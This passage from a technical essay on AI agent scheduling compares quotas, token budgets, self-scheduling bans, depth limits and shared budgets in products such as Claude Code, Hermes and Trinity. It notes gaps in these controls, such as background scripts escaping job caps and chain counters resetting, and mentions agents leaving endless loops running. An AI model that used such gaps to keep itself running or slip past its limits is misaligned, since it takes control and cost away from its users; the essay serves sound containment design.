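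Claude Code can't run that many in one session, because a scheduled prompt waits until the agent has finished its current reply. It also merges missed firings, so a job that comes due ten times while the agent is busy runs once afterwards. If each run takes two minutes, a session can fit in at most 1,440 ÷ 2 = 720 runs a day, or 1 percent of the nominal figure. Those 720 runs would still cost $540 at the heartbeat price.

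Running jobs one at a time limits the agent's total working time, so the maximum number of runs depends on how long each one takes. Runs of 30 seconds would raise the maximum to 2,880 a day, and runs of ten minutes would lower it to 144, though the longer runs may well use more tokens in total.

The limit also makes jobs run late when the scheduler is overloaded. Suppose 49 pointless jobs fire every minute and the hourly build check is the fiftieth job. If the scheduler takes waiting jobs in the order they came due, the build check waits about 98 minutes for the other 49. By then its next firing has come due and merged with the first. The check therefore runs every two hours instead of every hour, and each run starts more than an hour and a half late.

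Merging is harmless for a job like the build check, since one late run still checks the current state of the build. It can lose information when each firing covers different work. If three firings of a job that summarises the last hour's error messages become one, the summary will miss earlier messages unless the agent is prompted to cover everything since the previous run.

Other schedulers can run several jobs at once. Claude's cloud tasks, for example, normally start a new session for each run, so one run doesn't have to wait for another to end. These tasks need a separate limit on the number of runs.

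### Limits on runs

Anthropic has changed its limits on cloud tasks several times. When it launched them as "routines", it allowed Pro users 5 runs a day, Max users 15, and Team and Enterprise users 25, with more available for extra payment (*Introducing routines in Claude Code*). An hourly build check would have used up a Pro user's allowance in five hours.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* described a daily cap that exempted one-off runs. By November, Anthropic had replaced the daily cap with hourly limits, one for each way of starting a run. One-off runs now count towards the same limit as other scheduled runs, and nobody can pay to exceed it. Anthropic doesn't explain the changes, but under the exemption an agent could have avoided the cap by replacing a recurring job with a series of one-off runs.

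A daily cap limits the total, but a runaway job can use it up in a few minutes. An hourly cap spreads runs out but allows far more over a day. For runs that other software starts over the web, Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API* sets a limit of 30 an hour per cloud task, which allows up to 720 a day.

ChatGPT limits tasks triggered by an email, a Slack message or GitHub activity to 30 runs an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's tasks. Since 30 × 24 = 720, the daily limit adds almost nothing. A daily limit of 200 would still allow a busy morning but would stop a task that ran 30 times an hour all day.

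By default, *Springdrift* allows 20 autonomous cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour. A cycle is one pass through the agent's main loop, during which the agent can hand tasks to seven specialist agents. Each specialist has its own turn limit, and those limits add up to 49 turns. Twenty cycles that each used every specialist once could therefore take 980 turns, not counting the main agent's, which is a good reason to limit tokens as well.

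### Limits on tokens and money

A token limit is closer to what the owner cares about, but its effect depends on when the scheduler applies it. In *Springdrift*, the token limit takes effect before the cycle limit when cycles average more than 25,000 tokens.

The $6,000 Claude Code loop ran every half hour, well under 20 runs an hour, but by the end a single call used more than *Springdrift*'s hourly token budget. *Springdrift* would then skip later jobs for the rest of that hour. Unless it also interrupts the run in progress, the loop could still start one oversized run every hour, which would cost roughly half as much as running every half hour.

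Stopping the loop properly would take either a token cap that ends each run when it reaches its limit, or a budget over a longer period. The hourly budget allows up to 12 million tokens a day. At the $6.25 per million tokens implied by the heartbeat story, that would cost $75 a day, or $2,250 over 30 days.

Software can also look for runs that use unusually many tokens. *Springdrift* has a diagnostic tool that flags cycles using more than three times the average. This would catch a sudden jump but could miss a conversation that grows steadily. If each run adds the same amount of text, the latest run always uses less than twice the average of all runs so far. A fixed token limit per run would catch steady growth once a run exceeded the limit.

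Anthropic caps spending directly for organisations that pay by use. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly maximums of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers, and an organisation can set its own limit. If an organisation reaches its tier's maximum, its requests fail until the first day of the next month, unless it asks for a higher limit sooner.

That would have contained the $6,000 loop on either of the two lower tiers, but it is a harsh way to stop one job. A forgotten job that costs $75 a day reaches $500 within a week, and then every other program the organisation runs on the same account stops too, including any that serve customers. They may stay down for more than three weeks. A separate, smaller budget for scheduled runs would stop only those runs.

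### What happens at the limit

Schedulers respond to a full list or a spent budget in several ways, and each one hurts somebody.

| Response | Example | Who loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse the new job | ChatGPT and Kindo when the list is full | The user whose new job is more useful than the old ones |
| Replace the old job | A second loop in a Hermes session | The user who still needed the first loop |
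| Delay and merge runs | Claude Code sessions | Anyone who needs a result on time |
| Skip runs | *Springdrift* when a budget is spent | The owner of whichever job is due next |
| Drop events | Claude's cloud tasks that respond to GitHub | Anyone whose event arrives after the limit |
| Return an error | Claude's cloud tasks started over the web | The calling program, if it doesn't try again |

Refusing new jobs at the limit is easy to understand, and Kindo makes it easier by showing usage such as "3 / 5 scheduled agents used" before anyone creates a job. But refusal favors old jobs over new ones. If an agent has filled the list with stale checks, the scheduler keeps running them and refuses a new reminder to renew a certificate.

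ChatGPT's limits are low enough to affect ordinary users. In a *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for at least ten task slots on the Plus plan because five fill up quickly with occasional reminders and monitoring. The user considers the Pro plan too expensive to buy just for more slots. Connecting a financial account may also make ChatGPT create a weekly update that the user didn't ask for. OpenAI doesn't say whether this update takes up a slot, which would leave a Plus user with four for other tasks.

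A full list also gives the agent a reason to delete jobs. An agent in Claude Code can do this, and it may pick the wrong job. It would be safer for the scheduler to show the user the list, with each job's last useful result, and let the user choose which job to delete.

Skipping runs affects whichever jobs come due late in the hour. Suppose a *Springdrift* agent has a pointless job that fires every two minutes from 09:00. It uses up the hour's 20 cycles by 09:38. An important check at 09:10 still runs, but one at 09:45 doesn't. A check scheduled for 45 minutes past every hour would never run while the pointless job existed.

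Dropping events causes similar problems. Anthropic discards events over the hourly limit. Suppose a cloud task reviews every proposed code change for security problems, and an automated tool proposes a hundred routine updates in ten minutes. These could use up the limit, and a risky change proposed just afterwards would get no review. ChatGPT may group several events into one run, which makes this less likely.

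The scheduler could reduce these harms by reserving part of each quota for jobs that the user asked for directly. With a quota of 20 runs an hour, it might reserve five, so that jobs the agent created on its own initiative could never use more than 15. It could also delay a one-shot reminder until the next hour instead of skipping it, because a one-shot job has no later run.

### Per session, per account or per organisation

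Claude Code limits each session to 50 jobs, so a user with ten sessions open can have 500. Each session also runs its own queue, which raises the ceiling from 720 two-minute runs a day to 7,200. All ten sessions share the subscription's usage limit, but that limit also covers the user's own work, and scheduled runs could use up the allowance while the user is away.

ChatGPT's limit applies to each user, so opening another chat doesn't create more slots. Kindo counts jobs across the whole organisation. Five employees with one scheduled agent each fill the default quota, and a sixth can't add one unless a colleague turns one off or the company asks for and gets a higher limit. An organisation-wide cap controls the bill well, but one person's forgotten jobs can block everybody else.

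Limits work better at two levels. Anthropic limits web-triggered runs to 30 an hour for each cloud task and 100 an hour for the whole account. One runaway task therefore leaves 70 runs an hour for the others, and it takes four to use up the account's limit. The same approach would suit jobs that agents create in sessions, with a small limit for each job and session and a larger one for the user.

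### Making repeated creation harmless

A job list can easily fill up with copies of the same job if an agent sets up its schedule every time it starts. If the agent adds the hourly build check on each start and nobody removes the copies, it fills all 50 slots in a Claude Code session after 50 starts, and the check runs 50 times an hour.

Cloudflare's toolkit prevents duplicate schedules by making recurring schedules idempotent, so repeating a request has the same effect as making it once. A developer can put the line that schedules an eight o'clock digest in the agent's start-up code, and Cloudflare stores one entry however often the agent starts. This has no drawback for the user, and it stops copies better than a quota does because it blocks the second entry, while a quota of fifty would not act until the fifty-first.

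Duplicate requests for a Cloudflare job are easy to detect because they name the same method. Duplicate prompts are harder to detect. "Check whether the build has finished" and "See if the build is done" describe one job, but a program that compares the text would store both. A scheduler could ask the agent for a short key, such as `build-check`, and let a new job replace the old one with the same key. This would work only if the agent chose the same key each time.

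Showing the agent its existing jobs would help with that. *Springdrift* shows the agent its pending and overdue jobs on every cycle, so it doesn't have to remember to look them up before creating another.

Hermes avoids duplicate loops by allowing only one per session. Nous Research tells users who want several loops to open more sessions or use cron jobs. The rule is simple, but a user who has a loop watching a build will lose it by asking for another to watch a queue.

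Even a single job can produce duplicate runs. When an outside program starts a cloud task over the web, Anthropic creates a new session for every successful request and offers no key for recognising repeated requests. If the program doesn't receive the reply and tries again, the task runs twice. Kindo advises users to design scheduled agents so that a second run does no harm. For example, an agent that sends a weekly report could first check whether this week's report has already gone out.

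### Should every run count the same?

A one-line reminder takes one slot, the same as an agent that reads a hundred emails. OpenAI's examples of scheduled tasks include a reminder for a mother's birthday and an hourly check of Gmail for delivered packages. Each takes one of the five slots on the Plus plan, though the birthday reminder presumably runs once a year and the package check 8,760 times.

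Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, describe an open-source framework for personal agents that separates scheduled tasks into four modes: a notification, a script, an agent, and a script combined with an agent. They want a task to use tokens only to the extent that it needs reasoning. The split also suggests a different limit for each mode:

| Mode | What each firing uses | Suitable limit |
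| --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | The user's attention | Messages per day |
| Script | Computer time and requests to other services | Shortest interval |
| Agent | Tokens | Tokens per run and per day |
| Script and agent | Mostly computer time, plus tokens when the agent runs | Shortest interval and tokens per day |

The hourly build check could use the combined mode. A short script would check the build's status on the build server and start the agent only when the build had finished. Over a week, the script would run 168 times and the agent once. If an agent run costs $0.05, the bill falls from $8.40 to $0.05, and running the script every five minutes wouldn't raise it. The watcher programs in *ReLiveGym* saved money in the same way on the hourly price check.

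Jobs that don't call a model still need limits. A script that checks a website every second can overload it, and a user who gets fifty notifications an hour will learn to ignore them all. A faulty script can also fail to start the agent when it should, without the user knowing. The scheduler must classify each job by what it does, because an agent could otherwise label an expensive job as a script to get a looser limit.

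Counting jobs equally also encourages people to combine them. Kindo recommends merging similar agents because a single agent with several steps is often more efficient. Merging five daily reports into one job frees four slots but may save few tokens, since the agent still has to write all five reports. If one step fails, the user may also lose the other reports.

### Where the numbers come from

None of these limits comes with published evidence that its number is right. *Springdrift* gives no reason for choosing 20 cycles or 500,000 tokens, and its trial run barely tested them. The agent recorded 494 cycle summaries over 19 operating days, about 26 a day including cycles its operator started, while the limit allows 480 autonomous cycles a day.

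Kindo says its quotas exist to keep the platform stable, and Nous Research wants its cap of 100 firings to stop an unattended loop from using tokens forever. Neither reason explains why a limit is 5 or 100. ChatGPT's limits rise from 3 to 15 with the plan, which suggests that OpenAI chose them partly to sell subscriptions. Such limits may still stop a runaway job, but Pro users are no less likely than Free users to forget a job.

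An owner can set a more defensible limit by starting from a budget. A budget of $2 a day for scheduled runs allows 40 runs of a job that costs $0.05 each time, but only two of a job that costs $0.75. No single cap on runs suits both jobs, so it makes sense to set the token or money limit first and add a looser cap on runs to catch faults. If the budget is too tight, the agent wakes too rarely, which could badly hurt its results in *ReLiveGym*.

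Companies that run schedulers on their own servers could check their limits by counting how many accounts reach the limit each month, and how often users who are refused a job delete an old one and try again. Many users doing this would suggest that the limit is too low. If accounts stay at the limit while nobody opens the results, that would suggest it is too high.

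## Should a scheduled run be allowed to schedule further runs?

A quota limits how much an agent can schedule, but scheduled runs that create more jobs can still fill it. Some products prevent this by removing the scheduling tool from scheduled runs. However, the agent then can't use those runs to schedule a follow-up that turns out to be needed, such as checking whether a supplier has replied.

### Removing the tool

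Hermes starts each scheduled job in a new session without the scheduling tool, a restriction Nous Research calls a "recursion guard". The model can't call a tool it doesn't have, so the guard works even if the model misreads its prompt or reads a web page with instructions to create a job.

A misread prompt is probably the easiest way for scheduled jobs to start multiplying. Suppose the stored prompt for the build check were "Check every hour whether the build has finished". At 15:00 a new session would receive this text without the conversation that led to it. The model could reasonably read it as a request for an hourly job and create one. Both jobs would have the same prompt, so at 16:00 each could create another. Leaving the schedule out of the prompt avoids the problem, but that depends on how the agent worded the prompt when it stored the job.

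PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, has a similar ban in its run policy, a set of rules that a developer attaches to scheduled runs. By default, the policy removes the scheduling tool before the run starts. It also removes interactive messaging tools, because nobody is there to answer. The policy restores both afterwards, so the same agent can still schedule jobs in an ordinary chat.

A developer can easily lift PraisonAI's ban by accident. Suppose they want to block shell commands and file access as well, and write this:

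```
RunPolicy(denied_toolsets={"shell", "filesystem"})
```

The new deny list replaces the default one, so the scheduled run loses its shell but gets its scheduling tool back. PraisonAI warns about this and explains how to add to the default list, but it also uses this exact line on the same page as an example of blocking risky tools. Listing the permitted tools instead is safer. If a developer allows only `search` and `summarise`, the policy removes every other tool, including any scheduling tool that PraisonAI adds later.

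Other frameworks treat self-scheduling as a feature. Agno's *Manage cron schedules directly from an agent with the new SchedulerTools toolkit* (2026) announces tools that let an agent create, change, trigger and delete schedules during a run. Suggested uses include adjusting how often the agent polls and cleaning up stale jobs. Agno's schedules start ordinary agent runs, so an agent with this toolkit could presumably use it in scheduled runs too.

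### Lifting the ban in Hermes

Nous Research now lets users lift the ban with a setting called `allow_agent_scheduling`, which is off by default. An older copy of its documentation has the ban but not the setting, so the company probably added it later. Nous Research names four uses:

- A scheduled run creates a one-shot follow-up to its own work.
- A job changes how often it runs.
- A "cron librarian" job goes through the whole list and updates, removes or adds jobs.
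- A job watches for something, reports it once and removes itself.

Rescheduling or deleting a job doesn't add to the job list. Only the follow-up, and sometimes the librarian, needs to create jobs. A scheduler could therefore let scheduled runs edit and delete jobs but not create them, which would stop jobs from multiplying and still allow the other uses. Hermes's setting is less selective because it gives a scheduled run the same control over the list as a chat session has.

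A scheduled run that can edit jobs could change an hourly job to fire every minute. The scheduling tool can also start an existing job immediately. When a user does this, Hermes doesn't count the extra run toward the job's repeat limit. If the same is true when an agent does it, a job could restart itself every minute without creating a new job or reaching its limit. Banning job creation alone wouldn't prevent this loop, so scheduled runs should also be barred from starting jobs immediately.

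Nous Research advises users to write prompts that list the existing jobs and update one by its ID, so that repeated runs don't create new jobs. This is only advice, and a model that skips the listing step can still add a duplicate.

#### Who owns the new jobs

Jobs that a scheduled run creates go into the same list as all the others, and the user can edit or delete them in the same way. But Hermes doesn't record which job created them, so neither the user nor a librarian job can easily separate the jobs a person asked for from those an agent added. A librarian might delete a server check that looks unused because it has reported nothing for months, even though the check is supposed to report nothing while the server is healthy.

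New jobs also inherit the destination for their results. A job that should report to the chat where it began instead reports wherever the job that created it does. If the first job only saves its results to a local file, its follow-ups do the same by default. This avoids sending messages to a session that no longer exists, but it also means that a job that sends no messages can create others that send none, and people may not notice them until the bill arrives.

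When a job removes itself, Hermes also deletes the job's saved output, so the user can't look up afterwards what the job did. The job's final message should therefore say that the job has ended.

#### Fixed chains

If the steps of a task are known in advance, scheduled runs don't need to create further jobs. Nous Research gives an example for its Hermes agent with three daily jobs. The first collects news stories at 7:00, the second picks the best five at 7:30, and the third drafts posts about them at 8:00. Hermes adds each job's latest output to the prompt of the next. The user creates all three jobs at the start, so the number of runs stays at three a day even if one goes wrong.

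The weakness is that a job doesn't wait for the one before it to finish. If collecting the stories takes 40 minutes one morning, the 7:30 job works from the previous day's list. This wouldn't happen if the first job scheduled the second when it finished.

### Self-paced loops

Claude Code's self-paced loop depends on self-scheduling, which Hermes bans. Each run sets the wake-up for the next, so the same ban would end the loop after the first wake-up.

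At the end of each run, the agent calls `ScheduleWakeup`, and Claude Code prints the chosen delay and the reason for it. For example, it might print that the agent will check again in ten minutes because the build is still running. If the agent instead uses the tool to stop the loop, Claude Code immediately cancels any pending wake-up.

If the agent forgets to do either, Claude Code's single fallback wake-up gives it a second chance. Suppose the agent forgets in 5 percent of runs. Without the fallback, a loop would have about a 0.02 percent chance of lasting 168 runs. With it, the chance is about 67 percent, because the loop ends early only if the agent forgets twice in a row. The fallback also causes one unnecessary run whenever the agent finishes its work but forgets the stop call.

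The seven-day expiry on the whole loop matters most when the user types `/loop` with no prompt. The agent then follows Anthropic's built-in maintenance instructions, which tell it to continue unfinished work, look after the current proposed code change, and hunt for bugs or simplify code if nothing else is pending. An agent can nearly always find something to simplify, so it may never decide the task is complete. The instructions forbid it to start new projects, and it can push or delete only to continue work the session already authorised.

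If a background session crashes and a self-paced loop's next wake-up comes due while the process is down, the loop stops. Claude Code shows a notice when the process restarts, and the user has to ask for the loop again. A recurring job only misses the firings that came due while the process was down. The loop is therefore less reliable than a recurring job, though it is safer if its user has forgotten it.

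The `ScheduleWakeup` tool schedules only the loop's own next run, which appears in the user's task list as a single one-shot job. This keeps the loop from branching. But the agent in a loop may also have `CronCreate`, and Anthropic's documentation of session jobs describes no rule against calling it there. Any recurring jobs it created would be separate from the loop, with their own expiry dates.

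### The arithmetic of multiplication

The figures in this part are calculations from simple assumptions, not measurements of any product.

If an hourly job adds a copy of itself every time it fires, and the copies do the same, the number of jobs doubles each hour and reaches 64 at the sixth firing. Claude Code's cap of 50 pending jobs would stop the growth at 50, but those jobs would still come due 1,200 times a day, compared with 24 for the original job. Without a cap, there would be 16.8 million jobs after a day. A seven-day expiry wouldn't prevent this, because none of the jobs would be more than a day old.

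Deleting jobs that copy themselves one at a time doesn't work, because the remaining jobs keep making copies. Hermes has an emergency stop, `hermes pause`, which prevents all scheduled jobs from starting but doesn't interrupt runs already in progress. The user has to delete the copies before lifting the pause, because Hermes catches up on overdue work once the pause ends.

#### A chain that never grows

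A one-shot job that schedules one successor fires, creates the next job and disappears, so only one job is ever pending. Even a cap of two pending jobs would never stop the chain. Expiry dates on individual jobs don't stop it either, because every job in the chain is new. With a one-minute delay, the chain runs 1,440 times a day indefinitely.

A quota on runs slows a chain of runs that schedule further runs, but doesn't end it. *Springdrift*'s default of 20 cycles an hour would still let the chain run 480 times a day. To end it, the scheduler has to be able to identify all these jobs as part of the same chain.

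#### When occasional mistakes add up

Most jobs won't create a new job every time they fire, but might do so by mistake now and then. Let *L* be the number of times a job fires during its life, and *p* the probability that a firing creates another job of the same kind. Each job then creates *p* × *L* others on average:

```
p × L < 1    the jobs die out
p × L > 1    the jobs can keep multiplying
```

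Francis Galton and Henry Watson used the same reasoning in the 1870s to ask whether family names die out. A surname can last forever only if fathers have more than one son each on average, and the same applies to the number of new runs that each scheduled run creates.

| Job | Firings in its life (*L*) | Growth is possible if *p* exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly, stops when a build ends after two checks | 2 | 50% |
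| Daily, expires after seven days | 7 | 14% |
| Hourly, expires after seven days | 168 | 0.6% |
| Hourly, runs for a year | 8,760 | 0.01% |

Mistakes do limited damage when each job creates fewer than one new job on average. If an hourly job lasts seven days and creates another like it in 0.3 percent of its firings, the first job and all its descendants total about two jobs on average. At 1 percent, the jobs still die out by chance about a third of the time, and otherwise multiply until something stops them.

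Giving jobs shorter lifetimes therefore helps to prevent them from multiplying as well as from being forgotten. In Hermes, recurring jobs have no end date by default. If the user lifts the ban, any constant chance that a firing creates another such job, however small, eventually leads to growth. Starting from one hourly job, if every job has a 1 percent chance of creating another hourly job each time it fires, the average number of jobs would reach 50 after about 16 days, so a user who reviews the list every week would have time to notice.

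The model's weakest assumption is that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every firing. If a prompt leads an agent to create an hourly job once, the agent will probably do it again, because each run starts from the same text. Most real jobs may have a probability near zero and a few may have one near 100 percent, and the number of those few would double with each round of firings. Nobody has published an estimate of *p*.

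### Chain depth

A depth limit lets scheduled runs create follow-ups but stops long chains. It needs a counter that passes from each run to the triggers it creates:

1. A run that a person starts has depth 0.
2. When a run creates a trigger, the scheduler adds one to the run's depth and stores the result with the trigger.
3. When the trigger fires, the new run takes the stored depth.
4. If a new trigger would exceed the limit, the scheduler refuses it.

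The scheduler has to keep the counter itself. If the agent supplied the number, a confused or misled agent could give the wrong one.

Suppose each run creates two one-shot jobs and the depth limit is five. The person's run leads to 2 runs at depth 1, then 4, 8, 16 and 32 at depths 2 to 5. The last 32 runs cannot create more, so the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 runs. The total grows quickly with the number of jobs each run creates, and even faster if those jobs are recurring. The last column of the table assumes that each run creates an hourly job that lasts seven days.

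| Depth limit | One one-shot per run | Two one-shots per run | One hourly job per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 runs | 3 runs | 169 runs |
| 2 | 3 runs | 7 runs | 28,393 runs |
| 3 | 4 runs | 15 runs | 4.8 million runs |
| 5 | 6 runs | 63 runs | 135 billion runs |

A depth limit of 1 has the same effect as a ban on self-scheduling, except that a scheduled run could still edit and delete jobs. A higher limit makes sense only if scheduled runs can't create recurring jobs or if a quota also applies. Most follow-ups are one-shot jobs, so limiting scheduled runs to creating one-shot jobs would block few of them.

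Depth counts the runs in a chain where each run schedules the next, and doesn't measure how long the runs have continued or how much they have cost. A depth limit would not have stopped the $6,000 Claude Code loop, because every firing of an ordinary recurring job has depth 1. But a limit of eight would end a self-paced loop after eight minutes to eight hours, even if the user was still waiting for the result.

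#### When the scheduler loses track

Trinity, Ability AI's platform for running AI agents, uses a depth limit. According to Ability AI's *Scheduling*, when an agent starts one of the platform's schedules itself, the run counts as one more hop in a chain, just as a message from one agent to another does. By default, Trinity rejects any hop past the eighth before it runs and labels the error as one the agent shouldn't retry. Retries of a failed run keep the same depth, so a run can't reset the counter by failing.

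A hop limit would stop a job that keeps starting itself immediately, as could happen in Hermes with the ban lifted. It would also have ended a conversation like the nine-day one between Ash and Flux, if both agents had been on Trinity and used its messaging tool. On Discord, their messages would not have carried a hop count.

In Trinity, a job started by a timer or a web request always begins a new chain. An agent with permission to manage schedules could reach the eighth hop and create a schedule that fires a few minutes later, and that run would get the full allowance of hops again. Trinity's limit therefore restricts bursts of agents starting each other, but not a chain that continues through scheduled runs.

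Resetting the counter is simple and suits schedules that people make, which Ability AI probably had most in mind. A nightly report shouldn't fail because somebody set it up at the end of a long chain. Still, a scheduler could distinguish these schedules from ones that agents make by storing the depth when an agent creates the schedule and zero when a person does.

Hermes would need a new field to track chains of scheduled runs, because its job record has no place for the parent's ID or depth. Even with that field, a chain could go untracked if an event links two runs. If a scheduled run sends an email and the reply triggers another run, the scheduler receives a message from outside, which might come from a person or another agent. Counting every incoming message as a human request would let two agents email each other indefinitely.

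### Older solutions to the same problem

Developers had to deal with software that restarts itself long before AI agents could schedule jobs. GitHub Actions can run a workflow whenever a code repository changes, so a workflow that changes the repository could keep restarting itself. To prevent this, GitHub gives each workflow a temporary access token, and with a few exceptions, changes made with that token don't start new workflows.

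The rule is similar to Hermes's ban, and developers often find it inconvenient. If one workflow prepares a code change and another should test it, the tests may not start. A common solution is to give the first workflow a personal access token, so that GitHub treats its changes as a person's, but this removes the rule's protection as well as its restriction. GitHub also offers a more controlled way to start one workflow when another finishes, and limits these chains to three levels.

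Salesforce, which sells business software, lets a type of background job called a queueable start only one other queueable when it runs. This stops jobs from multiplying, but a chain of single jobs could still continue forever. Salesforce limits chains to five jobs in its free developer accounts. Other accounts have no such limit by default, but developers can set a maximum depth for their own chains.

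Amazon's cloud service AWS Lambda runs short programs in response to events. If a program adds a message to the same queue that starts it, it can run thousands of times before anyone notices the charges. Lambda passes tracing data along with the messages, so it can recognise runs that belong to one chain. After about 16 runs, it stops the chain and notifies the account's owner. Detection works only if the chain passes through certain Amazon services that preserve the tracing data. A counter that disappears in Discord or email has the same weakness. Owners can turn detection off for programs that are supposed to loop.

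A limit of 16 chained runs is sensible for Lambda because its programs often run seconds apart, and a chain that long is usually a bug. An agent that checks a build every ten minutes reaches 16 runs in under three hours and may be working correctly. These platforms' limits are therefore poor guides for agents, though their methods of tracking a chain would work.

### Limits that follow the whole family

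A scheduler can give the first job an end date or a budget that also applies to every job descended from it, instead of counting steps. Each new job would carry the first job's ID so that the scheduler could check the limit across all of them. Claude Code's self-paced loop works this way with its seven-day expiry.

The table compares these inherited limits with the others in three cases: an hourly job that copies itself every time it fires, a one-shot job that schedules its successor an hour later, and an ordinary hourly check that the user has forgotten.

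| Limit | Job that copies itself | One-shot chain | Forgotten hourly check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 pending jobs | Stops growing at 50 jobs, which run 1,200 times a day | No effect | No effect |
| Seven-day expiry for each job | Doesn't stop the growth | No effect | Ends after 168 runs |
| Self-scheduling ban | Only the original continues | Ends after 1 run | No effect |
| Depth limit of five | Still reaches 12,951 jobs after a day | Ends after 5 runs | No effect |
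| Inherited end date, seven days away | Doubles every hour until then | Ends after 168 runs | Ends after 168 runs |
| Shared budget of 168 runs | Ends in the eighth hour | Ends after 168 runs | Ends after 168 runs |

The inherited end date and the shared budget both stop all three, but the end date lets the copying job keep doubling for a week, while the budget stops it after 168 runs. The budget needs no rule about depth or about which kinds of job a run may create, because every run counts toward the same total. An ordinary hourly job can still run for the whole week. The scheduler could count tokens or money instead of runs, which would also protect against expensive runs.

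A faulty follow-up job can use up the runs that the original job still needs. If the hourly build check creates a follow-up that runs every minute, both stop within about three hours, and the user may never hear that the build has finished. To prevent this, a job could give each new job a fixed share of its own remaining runs. If a job with 168 runs left gives half to its first follow-up, and each follow-up does the same, the shares are 84, 42, 21, 10, 5, 2 and 1, rounded down. The last job has nothing to pass on, so the chain stops after seven follow-ups, and the original keeps its 84 runs whatever the others do. Dividing the budget this way limits the chain's length without a separate counter, but a useful follow-up may get too few runs.

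An inherited end date can also block a follow-up that somebody needs. If a recurring job ends on Tuesday and its last run emails a supplier, a check on Wednesday would fall after the end date. The scheduler could allow a single one-shot job after that date, if that job can't schedule others, or ask the user to extend the date for the whole family of jobs.

The shared ID would also make cleanup easier. Today, a user who deletes a Hermes job has to read through the list to find any jobs it created. If each job stored the ID of the first one, the scheduler could show how many descendants a job has and offer to delete them together.

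## Do the limits cover every way an agent can set a trigger?

Usually they don't. Approval gates, expiry rules, quotas and bans on self-scheduling mostly belong to a single scheduling tool, so they apply only to jobs created with that tool. An agent that can also run shell commands, or use a calendar or automation service for its user, has other ordinary ways to make something happen later.

### A script in place of a job

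Suppose the programmer asks Claude Code to report when the build has finished. The agent could create a recurring job, or it could write a short background script that checks the build server every minute and prints a line when the build is done.

The script is arguably the better choice, since it reacts within a minute and uses no tokens while it waits, and the agent isn't evading anything by using it. Anthropic provides a tool for this purpose, Monitor, which runs a script in the background and passes each line of its output to the model. Claude may choose Monitor by itself when a user asks for a loop without giving an interval.

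Claude Code's cap of 50 and its seven-day expiry apply to scheduled tasks, not to background scripts, so the more convenient choice, a background script, also has fewer limits. The two endless shell loops that Ash left running in *Agents of Chaos* were also background scripts rather than scheduled tasks.

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve the script but not a job. That helps only if the user notices that the script has no end.

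Some leftover scripts end by accident. Claude Code doesn't restart a closed session's background commands and monitors when a user resumes the session. Anthropic says that on macOS and Linux, Claude Code also terminates background commands if the operating system reports a critical memory shortage and the session has been idle for 30 minutes. A small script that checks one web address may never cause such a shortage.

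### Three places for the rules

| Place | What a rule there covers | Set-up | Cost in flexibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's instructions | Anything the agent does, if it follows them | A few sentences | Very little |
| The scheduling tool | Jobs created with that tool | Usually built in | Moderate, because limits can differ from job to job |
| The host or account | Every process on the host, or every action through the account | A separate login, container or account that somebody maintains | High, because the rule also stops useful work |

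An instruction covers more kinds of trigger than any other limit. For example, "Before you start anything that continues after this reply, tell me and give it an end time" applies to jobs, scripts and calendar entries. However, a model can misread or lose an instruction. *Agentao* treats the model as an unreliable component that may misunderstand policy, and doesn't count natural-language instructions as a security boundary. Instructions are still the best way to handle questions of judgement, such as whether a one-time request needs a recurring job.

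Rules in the scheduling tool are precise because the scheduler tracks each job's interval, age and number of firings. It can let a daily digest run for 49 days and an expensive half-hourly check run for two days.

The host is the operating system, container (an isolated environment that the owner can delete as a unit) or company platform that the agent runs on. If the owner deletes the container after each run, any script inside ends with it, however the agent started it. But the host has little information about what each process is for, so a rule that ends all processes after eight hours stops a forgotten script and also a test server that a colleague needs overnight. On a home computer, where the agent usually runs under the user's own login, the operating system can't easily distinguish the agent's scripts from the user's.

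Deleting a container doesn't remove a reminder stored with a calendar company. For connected services, the limit has to be in the permissions of the agent's account. If that account can read the build status but can't create schedules on the build server, the build server doesn't need a local rule. Somebody has to set these permissions for each service, and some services don't offer such fine-grained ones.

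### Hive: taking the timer away from the agent

Hive's designer, Andy Anderson of IBM Research, moved scheduling to the host to keep his agents running, not to restrain them. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* describes how he used AI coding agents to maintain KubeStellar Console, an open-source dashboard for managing server clusters. He first relied on the agents' own loops, cron jobs and wake-ups. Sessions stopped at permission prompts, loops stopped firing, long conversations pushed the instructions out of the model's context, and usage limits ended sessions, which nothing restarted. Some mornings he found that every agent had been idle for hours.

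In Hive, the operating system starts a small program called the governor every five minutes. The governor counts the open issues and proposed code changes across all the projects and picks one of four modes, which sets how often four specialised agents wake. The agents read a policy file, do their work and go back to waiting. The last column below is calculated from the published intervals.

| Items waiting | Scanner | Reviewer | Architect | Outreach | Wake-ups a day |
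| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 20 | 10 min | 10 min | Paused | Paused | 288 |
| 11 to 20 | 15 min | 15 min | Paused | Paused | 192 |
| 3 to 10 | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 180 |
| 2 or fewer | 30 min | 1 hour | 30 min | 30 min | 168 |

A fifth agent, the supervisor, runs every five minutes in every mode, which adds 288 wake-ups a day. The total therefore falls only from 576 a day at the busiest to 456 when almost nothing is waiting. Anderson presents the governor as a way to match effort to workload, and it does shift effort between agents. But to save money in quiet periods, an owner would have to lengthen the intervals, starting with the supervisor's.

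Hive also has a limit that the scheduling tools described so far lack. After three failed attempts to fix an issue, it marks the issue as skipped and notifies the operator. Without this limit, Anderson writes, the fixing loop would retry the same issue every 15 minutes forever, or 96 times a day. The limit is set on the task, so it applies no matter which trigger started the attempt.

The agents can't choose when they wake. A Hive agent that learns of an announcement due at 13:30 can't arrange to wake at 13:40 and has to wait for its next turn. That hardly matters for repository maintenance. The design also gives the agents less reason to leave something running, but it doesn't by itself prevent a coding agent with a shell from doing so.

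The evidence is one maintainer's account of one deployment that was about a week old. Anderson says the change eliminated the loop failures, but he gives no count of failures before or after it. He also changed several things at once, including the number of agents and their roles. He credits Hive with a jump in merged code changes from 40 a day in March to 81 a day in April. But Hive ran for only the last part of April, and he says it merged "20+" changes by itself in its first week, while the April average works out to more than 500 a week. The reliability claim is plausible, because operating systems have restarted crashed programs on a schedule for decades, but how much the change helped is unknown.

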